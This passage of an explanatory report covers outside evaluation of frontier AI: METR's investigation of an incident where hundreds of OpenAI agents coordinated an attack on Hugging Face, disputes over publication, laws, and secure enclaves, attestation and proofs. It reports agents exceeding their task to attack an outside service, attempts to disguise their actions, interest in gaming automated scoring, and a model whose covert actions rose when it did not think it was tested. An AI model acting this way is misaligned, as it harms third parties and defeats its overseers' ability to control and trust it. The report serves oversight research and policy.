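They could not send any prompts to the main model in the incident, which had produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest batch. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted this internal model, and said that its own researchers had no access to it either. An investigator who suspects that an agent acted out of a particular motive would normally change the situation slightly and see whether the agent still does the same thing. Here they could only read what the agents had written at the time.

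The 1,300 transcripts were also too long for people to read in full. Many ran to several million tokens, and even at one million each, a person reading 300 words a minute would need about 27 years of full-time work to finish them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth.

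METR warns that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. In one case, an analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the write-up, thought the first might have been too harsh. METR found no sign that either agent was lying, but using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate itself is clearly not ideal.

#### What OpenAI could remove

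The agreement guaranteed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the public report. For example, METR quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times in its private report to OpenAI, and OpenAI limited the published version to 30 quotations. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least learn whether the evaluators think something important is missing. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

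METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Other auditors in the same position probably feel the same pressure, but few are this frank about it.

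#### What the investigation established

Despite these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with each other, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and took part anyway. Some also experimented with disguising their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful attempts.

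The investigation also gave a different account of the motive. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's first account as agents breaking in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automated scoring worked. This matters for preventing a repeat, because locking away the solutions would not have removed that motive.

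METR could check for itself whether OpenAI had supplied nearly all the relevant data. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They could not have said this after their first visit, when they were working with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On their third visit, they discovered that a word they had taken for the name of a phase in the agents' project was the name of an agent.

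OpenAI published its own account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. In it, OpenAI says that it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest improvements, and that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis. METR did not see this report before publication and had not agreed to check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered both reports and noted that some matters remained undisclosed. The METR report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did and said during one week, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of its security or its repairs.

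#### Was it independent?

Readers disagreed about the investigation in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong. One said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and objected to using an AI model to investigate models like itself. Another argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people again. This commenter praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Others replied that OpenAI had twice extended the visit when the first data proved inadequate, and that a limited outside report was much better than OpenAI's account alone.

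Both sides have a point. The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions about the questions they were allowed to ask. But OpenAI had the final say on the questions, dates and data, and it could have ended the investigation after two days. The critic compared this with the US National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate a plane crash.

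In July, METR called on companies to log incidents of this kind and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. It has continued to work inside AI companies and has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR's second such project in a few months.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more freedom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

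Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, however, that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Reuters relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some evaluators.

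The companies' replies to Reuters partly confirm the story. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said firms new to its models have to submit their reports for review and approval until they know the models better. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports, but said it normally cuts confidential details and evaluators are allowed to mention any large cuts.

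OpenAI's description fits the Hugging Face report fairly well, but not METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI's staff had to approve the entire post. OpenAI may have changed its policy between June and October, or it may apply different rules to different projects. Outsiders can't tell which, because most of the contracts are private.

Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but another person told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a model was trained may be valuable to a competitor and also explain why the model gives deceptive answers. If the developer has the final say on what counts as a secret, it can cite secrecy to remove an embarrassing finding. A rule that evaluators may always disclose that something was redacted, and its general subject,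 would protect readers without revealing the secret.

Stronger protection for evaluators is apparently possible. According to a contract that Stan mentions and Reuters has seen, the companies already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent.

### Evaluators inside the company

A newer arrangement, in which an outside firm places staff inside the developer for a longer period, made the negotiations harder. These embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and talk to the people building it, instead of receiving a nearly finished model a week before release. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

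The companies worry that embedded evaluators could take what they learn to a competitor. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Barring simultaneous work is a normal precaution, though it would further reduce the number of available evaluators, which is already too low. Observation could do more damage, because employees may be less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem while a colleague is watching.

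The other difficulty is that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). No standards for such evaluations existed yet. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants must follow professional standards and answer to a regulator. An AI evaluator who disappoints a client could lose the contract without anyone outside learning why.

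Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. METR partly solves this problem by refusing payment, but it can't pay for its own computing on this scale, so it still relied on $400,000 of OpenAI's credits.

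### What the law requires

Legislators have started to take some of these decisions away from developers, but as of early December 2026, most of the rules require developers to publish documents rather than give outsiders access to their models.

| Rule | Status | Who chooses the outside checker | Access the checker gets | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The Commission, for its own evaluations | The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code | A summary of the training data |
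| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer | "Appropriate" access, usually for at least 20 business days | Summaries of safety documents, where necessary |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer, if it uses one | None guaranteed | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No audit required | None guaranteed | Safety framework |
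| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer | Enough for a yearly compliance audit | Summary of the audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The developer | Unclear until the standards appear | Unclear |
| Three federal proposals | Not law | The government, for its own evaluations | Varies, up to evaluators inside the company | Nothing yet |

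The European rules go furthest. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents aren't enough to establish whether it complies or if the model may pose a risk across the EU. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access. But this power is for investigating particular cases and doesn't give universities a right of access.

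The Code of Practice comes closer to helping ordinary researchers. Signatories have to bring in outside evaluators before releasing a model with serious risks, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, they must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought, and a version with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms include much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. But developers still choose the evaluators, using criteria they publish themselves, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

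In the United States, California and New York rely mainly on requiring developers to publish information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't guarantee those evaluators access. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

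Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission the audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

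A compliance audit checks whether a company does what it is supposed to do, not whether its model is safe. Much of its value depends on how specific the company's own promises are, because an auditor can't find that a company has crossed a threshold it never set. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, clear decision-making authority and genuinely independent audits.

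The federal government has relied on voluntary promises so far. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed under the White House accord of 29 September to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set.

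Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. As drafted, it would mean evaluators no longer needed an invitation, but they would be government employees or appointees, and academic researchers would still have to ask the developer for access.

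#### Do open-weight models get different treatment?

The EU AI Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on the scale of the whole EU market. The Code of Practice also accepts publishing a model's weights as one way to give evaluators access after release. A developer that publishes them meets much of the commitment to provide access without having to choose who evaluates the model.

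The American state laws mostly distinguish developers by size rather than by how they release their models. SB 53 covers both making a model available for copying or modification and selling access to it. A company with less than $500 million in revenue can avoid the strictest duties even if it publishes the weights of a very capable model. Meta has to comply for both Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder. The federal testing framework of August 2026, however, excludes American open-weight models.

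Open-weight models still need outside checks before release, because nobody can take the weights back afterwards. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous someone else could make it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside assessors reviewed the methods and results but did not repeat the tests, which needed a lot of computing power. At that stage, the assessors depended on OpenAI as much as evaluators of a cloud-only model depend on its provider. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough hardware could repeat the tests, investigate questions OpenAI had not agreed to, and publish the results without its approval.

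## Can independent checking be restored without releasing the weights?

Outsiders can regain part of what a download would give them while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer can share a model's internal signals, let auditors work on hardware that neither side can spy on, or prove mathematically which model gave an answer. It can also keep old versions running, or publish their weights once they are out of date. Researchers call it "structured access" when outsiders can run agreed tests without receiving the weights.

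### Interfaces that return internal signals

A developer can extend its API so that approved evaluators can send an instruction with a prompt, such as to record the activations of layer 40 or add certain numbers to them. The API then returns the recording or the changed answer. Goyal and colleagues found that a detector of familiar lies got most of the benefit of full access from one layer's activations, so even a limited interface could be useful.

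*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with the audit institute AVERI, describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning that OpenAI's commercial model o3 wrote before acting. When they removed remarks that the situation might be a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in other cases, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers can't run this experiment because they can't edit the model's reasoning partway through.

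Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being under evaluation 0.8% of the time, while its activations showed unspoken signs of this 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research therefore wants "access parity", meaning that outside evaluators should get an equivalent of any technique the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. The rule is sensible because nobody has to predict which techniques will matter.

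An interface that returns a model's internal activations can reveal too much, because activations can help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Llama 3.3 70B produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token across its 80 layers, so an evaluator who recorded everything would have more data than the weights contain after roughly 107,000 tokens. Running the evaluator's probe on the developer's side and returning only its scores is safer. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes something similar, with a standard interface for internal signals and a controlled exit that limits what data leaves.

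The evaluator still has to trust that the interface is connected to the right model and that the signals are real.

### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues match three levels of evaluator access to the European code's standards and specify what evaluators get at each level. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
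| Model | Answers, written reasoning, versions saved during training or without refusal training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics excluded from training, statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods, tool configurations, settings used in the product | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
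| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |

They think developers can clearly reach the second level today. They consider the third beyond current practice because, as they wrote in January 2026, white-box access "has not been piloted by external evaluators on closed source models".

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) complicates that statement. They write that many evaluators need and receive direct access to weights for some high-stakes work, including reading activations, but that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. If so, white-box testing of closed models does happen, but mostly by people the public would not call independent.

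### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so the company that owns the machine can't read it. An auditor and a developer can both send secret material into an enclave, run a test there, and take out only the results they agreed to release.

Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect both the developer and the auditor.

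Both sides also need to know what software the enclave is running, which they can check through remote attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate the key. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software. The person checking sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

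A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. Ideally, the auditor builds the same software from its public source code and compares the hashes. But the developer may want to black out parts of its code. Trask and colleagues allow this if a program can confirm that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two grids of numbers, and none that could send data out of the enclave.

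### What the pilots have tested

In a small first trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation.

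Two pilots in 2026 used much more capable models. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave spanning eight Nvidia H200 chips. It used a tool from the UK institute to copy out the model's activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave slowed this work by 33% to 38%. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software.

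That figure leaves out the slowdown from the tool itself. In one set of timings, the same work took 0.445 seconds in ordinary operation without an enclave and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave, almost five times as long. Most of the slowdown comes from the tool, which makes the processor issue instructions one by one instead of replaying a recorded sequence. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could remove part of this slowdown.

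In August, Google announced a pilot with a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the aim as keeping the test questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators. AVERI's prompts came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

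The Google pilot needed only one Nvidia H100 chip. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, put the enclave's overhead at under 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article. They say legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

They also list the places where the evaluators still had to trust Google:

- Google couldn't easily rewrite its model software to use only public components, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect.
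- Outsiders could read the source of the enclave's operating system but could not reproduce the exact builds.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The machines were Google's as well, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users of an enclave must trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware from physical attacks. The pilot is therefore good evidence that enclaves can keep test questions from leaking by accident, but weaker evidence that they would stop a developer determined to cheat on its own cloud.

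Evaluators in Google's pilot tested a closed model but saw only its answers. Pour Demain's pilot gave evaluators internal signals, but from a model anyone could download. A white-box audit of a closed model would have to give evaluators internal signals from a model they can't download. It would also need more hardware, since the largest models run on many machines at once.

These sources give no price for an audit. The closest figure is a two-year grant of $10,943,400 that Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenMined's work on enclaves, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. The grant funds development of the method, so the cost per audit could fall substantially if many developers used it.

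### Linking an audit to the public service

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that when a lab publishes safety results, no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one they are using. Attestation could connect the two as follows:

1. The developer computes the hash of its weights, say 7c41…, and publishes it.
2. The auditor checks the attestation report of an enclave. The developer then sends in the weights and the auditor sends in 2,000 test prompts, both encrypted.
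3. Software in the enclave hashes the weights it received and gets 7c41…. It runs the test and finds three harmful answers.
4. The enclave issues a signed record with the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes records of this kind.
5. A month later, a customer connects to the public service, which runs in another enclave. The customer's software sends a random number and gets back a signed report that includes the hash 7c41….
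6. The report also contains the key for the customer's encrypted connection, so the customer knows that the answers come from that enclave and not from another machine.

If all the checks succeed and the software is sound, the customer's answers come from the same weights the auditor tested. These checks provide much stronger evidence than a statistical comparison of answers, and they work for closed models.

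It doesn't show that the test was any good. If the auditor had asked ten easy questions, the signatures would be equally valid.

It also doesn't show that the rest of the product is unchanged, because a hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, the filters or a low-rank adapter. To rule out changes to these, the attestation has to cover every file that affects the answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to safety filters so that users can verify that a filter ran, although the filter can still miss what it should block.

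If the developer serves a compressed 4-bit version to save money, its hash won't match the original model's, so the auditor should test the compressed file.

Enclave software can also have bugs. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system and reported 28 issues in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Eight were high-severity and could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. Attestation confirms which software is running, but people still have to check that software for bugs.

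### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. An AI company could use one to show that a given answer came from a particular set of weights, without disclosing the weights. The customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker or cloud provider, because the guarantee is mathematical.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves, one layer at a time, that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer produces a proof for every layer that it turned its input into its output using the committed weights. The customer checks every proof, confirms that each layer's output matches the next layer's input, and compares the final output with the answer received.

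Cryptographic proofs of a model's answers take a lot of computing to produce. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 7B and 2.36 seconds to check it, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). At that rate, proving 1,000 answers would take four and a half days, and Llama 2 7B has less than 1% as many weights as Muse Spark Open.

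That paper proposes a faster method, in which the developer commits to the model's intermediate numbers and reveals those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44. But the developer has to include some of the weights in each proof, so a customer who collected enough proofs could learn a good deal about the model. The method is therefore less suitable for a developer whose main concern is secrecy.

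*FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial APIs and keeps the weights hidden. The work needed to prove an answer grows with the number of weights that answer uses, rather than with the size of the whole model. Muse Spark Open uses only about 5% of its weights for any one token, so the saving could be large, although a long answer will use more of them.

For now, enclaves require much less computation than proofs. Even if proofs become practical, they would mainly help detect model substitution. An auditor could confirm which model had answered but would learn nothing new about how it works.

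### Old versions, kept or released

Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to models even after newer ones have replaced them, so that others can repeat an evaluation and developers can't report only their best runs. Instead of keeping an old model running all the time, the developer could load it for a week twice a year and run everyone's requests then.

Preserving a model's weights allows independent checking only if outside researchers can use the model. OpenAI still had the main model from the Hugging Face incident, but the investigators could not use it. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models, but that promise gives researchers no right to use them. Replication also requires the developer to load the right file, and an enclave and a published hash could confirm that it did.

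A developer can go further and publish the weights of old models. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a year after launching Grok 2.

Publishing the hash at the time of the original audit would make a later release more useful. Anyone could confirm that the released file is the one the auditor tested, and then repeat the audit with better methods. People who had saved answers from the API could also compare them with the released model's answers to test whether the service had been running that model. A developer that expected these checks would have a reason to be honest from the start.

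Safety is a weaker objection to releasing a retired model's weights than a new model's, because by the time a developer retires a model, people can probably download a better one. The developer should still test whether this is true of each model before releasing it.

Developers have other reasons not to release a retired model. Its design may include secrets still used in the current one, and it may contain private information from its training data. Even if they do release it, that comes too late for anyone who had to decide whether to trust the model while it was in use.

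### Objections from developers and auditors

Developers worry most about theft. An outsider who can see a model's word probabilities can work out details such as the width of its layers, and one who can see its activations and gradients might also recover some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can work through an interface or on the developer's premises, where the developer can limit their access to what the task requires and log everything they do. Apollo Research has suggested using secure rooms for the most dangerous systems.

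Trade secrets are harder to protect, because evaluators can't unlearn what they learn. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights file can be sensitive. An enclave can hide the file and parts of the code, but not what an evaluator learns from talking to staff or reading about the training. Apollo Research proposes that studies of training runs start with versions of the model saved during training, and that access deepen gradually. Developers have little reason to reveal their methods to evaluators with unproven techniques, but evaluators need access to show that their techniques work.

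The third objection is staff time, which standard contracts and procedures would reduce, since the parties wouldn't have to negotiate each audit from scratch.

Auditors object that a developer can withdraw any access it grants. In the system Trask and colleagues describe, whoever launches the enclave can switch it off. An auditor could launch it instead, but the developer would still decide whether to send the weights. The signed result of a finished audit survives, however, so the developer can only prevent later audits.

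The same weakness affects embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised similar access in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November but argues that they fall short of that promise. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper led by Charnock, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear procedures for escalating concerns. These measures would make a withdrawal of access more visible, but only a binding contract or a law could prevent it.

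### Which loss each remedy repairs

| Remedy | What goes in | What comes out | What outsiders must still trust | Loss it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Prompts and instructions | Answers, internal signals or probe scores | That the developer uses the right model and returns real signals | Inspecting a model's internals, and some modification |
| Enclave for audits | Weights and secret tests, both encrypted | Agreed results with a signed record | The chip maker, the security of the machine and any code they can't inspect | Testing a closed model without revealing the questions |
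| Attested public service | A customer's request and a random number | An answer and a signed report on the weights and software | The same as above, and that the report covers filters and adapters | Checking that the service uses the audited weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights and a prompt | An answer and a proof | The proof software, and that the commitment matches the audited model | The same check, without trusting hardware |
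| Preserved version | New tests | New answers from an old model | That the developer loads the right file and keeps offering access | Replicating and extending earlier research |
| Later release of weights | Nothing | The old model's file | Nothing about the file, if the developer published its hash at the time of the audit | Full inspection and modification, but only of old models |

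## Do other products predict the effect better than Creative Cloud?

Most of these remedies last only as long as the developer chooses to offer them. Social media companies gave researchers access on that basis for years, and in 2023 and 2024 two of them took much of it away. Social media data resembles cloud-only AI more closely than Creative Cloud does, because it sits on the company's servers and researchers see only what the company lets them collect. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful contrast because outsiders could drive them on the road themselves, which is how they discovered that the cars behaved differently in official tests.

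### Research with Twitter's API and CrowdTangle

Twitter's API let researchers collect public posts in bulk. Free academic access covered about 10 million tweets a month, as Sheila Dang of Reuters reported. For larger projects, Twitter offered the Decahose, a cheap real-time sample of 10% of all tweets, which came to roughly a billion a month by March 2023. Researchers used this data to study how people respond to weather disasters and how to stop misinformation from spreading, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023). The Columbia Journalism Review (2023) counted thousands of papers written with it.

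CrowdTangle did a similar job for Facebook and Instagram. It counted the likes, comments, shares and reactions on public posts, so a journalist could track a false story as it spread from page to page. Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur created it in 2011 and offered it to publishers such as CNN. Facebook bought it in 2016.

Both tools let researchers see what people had posted and how others reacted, but not how the companies' algorithms selected what each user saw. In AI terms, this was closer to black-box access than to an inspection of the system.

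### The price rise and the shutdown

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. The following February the company told researchers it would end free academic access, and in late March it announced new prices. Its enterprise plans cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. In a letter that Common Dreams (2023) published, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research calculated that the most expensive plan supplied 80% fewer tweets than the Decahose at about 400 times the price. Each tweet therefore cost about 2,000 times as much.

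Before the change, researchers told the coalition about more than 250 projects that would be at risk. In September 2023 the coalition surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. According to The Japan Times (2023), they reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies of X, and most feared that the company would sue them.

The survey is good evidence of damage but doesn't measure its size well. The coalition campaigns for research access, and people who had lost a project had more reason to respond. The total also combines abandoned studies with ones that researchers moved to another platform. On the other hand, the survey misses studies that nobody proposed because the data had become too expensive.

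Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, despite protests from researchers and non-profit groups. According to The Washington Times (2024), its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covered Facebook pages, groups and events, and public profiles that were verified or had at least 25,000 followers. Applicants had to belong to a university or another non-profit organisation with research as a main purpose, which ruled out many newsrooms.

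A joint investigation by three journalism and transparency groups, published by CJR, compared the tools on eleven topics and found that the Content Library had fewer features. Researchers also said getting access was slow and cumbersome. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the library "a very good-faith effort", according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). Hundreds of researchers said it wasn't yet sufficient.

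### Privacy, misuse and other reasons

Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) says the Content Library was designed to meet new data-sharing rules and the company's own privacy and security standards. Meta had reason to worry about privacy and security. In 2018 the public learned that an academic had used an app to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and had passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Even when researchers are honest, people who post in public may not expect a university to keep copies of posts they later delete.

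Platforms raised similar objections when the EU was writing its rules on research access, arguing that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it negligently. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), reporting a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, notes that the same platforms regularly sell this data. That weakens the privacy argument considerably, particularly for X, because a customer who pays $210,000 a month will not necessarily handle the data more carefully than a university would.

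Meta may also have disliked what CrowdTangle showed. In 2021 people inside the company worried that the tool gave a misleading picture of its platforms, according to Social Media Today. The worry had some merit, because CrowdTangle counted reactions to a post rather than how many people saw it. But Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, rejected Clegg's account of the tool's history, telling Engadget that Facebook employees had trained academics to use it and "were very enthusiastic".

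AI developers can make the same privacy argument about records of users' conversations. The argument is weaker for a model's weights, where theft and misuse are the stronger objections.

### The legal route under Article 40

Before the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), access to platforms' internal data depended on voluntary initiatives, as the Irish media regulator explains in Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Article 40 of the act gives researchers rights against online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under paragraph 12, eligible researchers, including those at non-profits, can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service. Paragraph 4 covers internal data and has a stricter procedure, which opened on 29 October 2025:

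1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The project must concern a "systemic risk", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. The researcher must be free of commercial interests and have a plan for protecting the data.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, decides whether to approve the application.
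3. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger its security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.

*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that a platform that breaks the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

So far, researchers have applied for internal data through the procedure, but none has received any. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission (2026), *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*), and a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, almost eleven months after the procedure started, Bruns reported that regulators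 still had not approved any applications. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026)) says the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access to study Google's AI Overviews, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request it had filed.

Part of the delay comes from careful vetting, since the coordinators question each applicant over several rounds. Researchers also have to ask for data they have never seen. The act requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns calls these "underdeveloped and highly superficial". The act also doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by narrowing the term to aggregated, anonymised datasets they have defined in advance.

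The right to public data has had more effect, though slowly. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). If X meets the deadline, researchers in Europe will have a working legal route to public data almost four years after Twitter announced the end of free access.

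Outside the EU, researchers often have less to rely on. A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that they still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, the lead author of the taskforce's report, asks in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) who will be able to check independently whether Meta's new protections for teenagers work.

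#### ChatGPT joins the list

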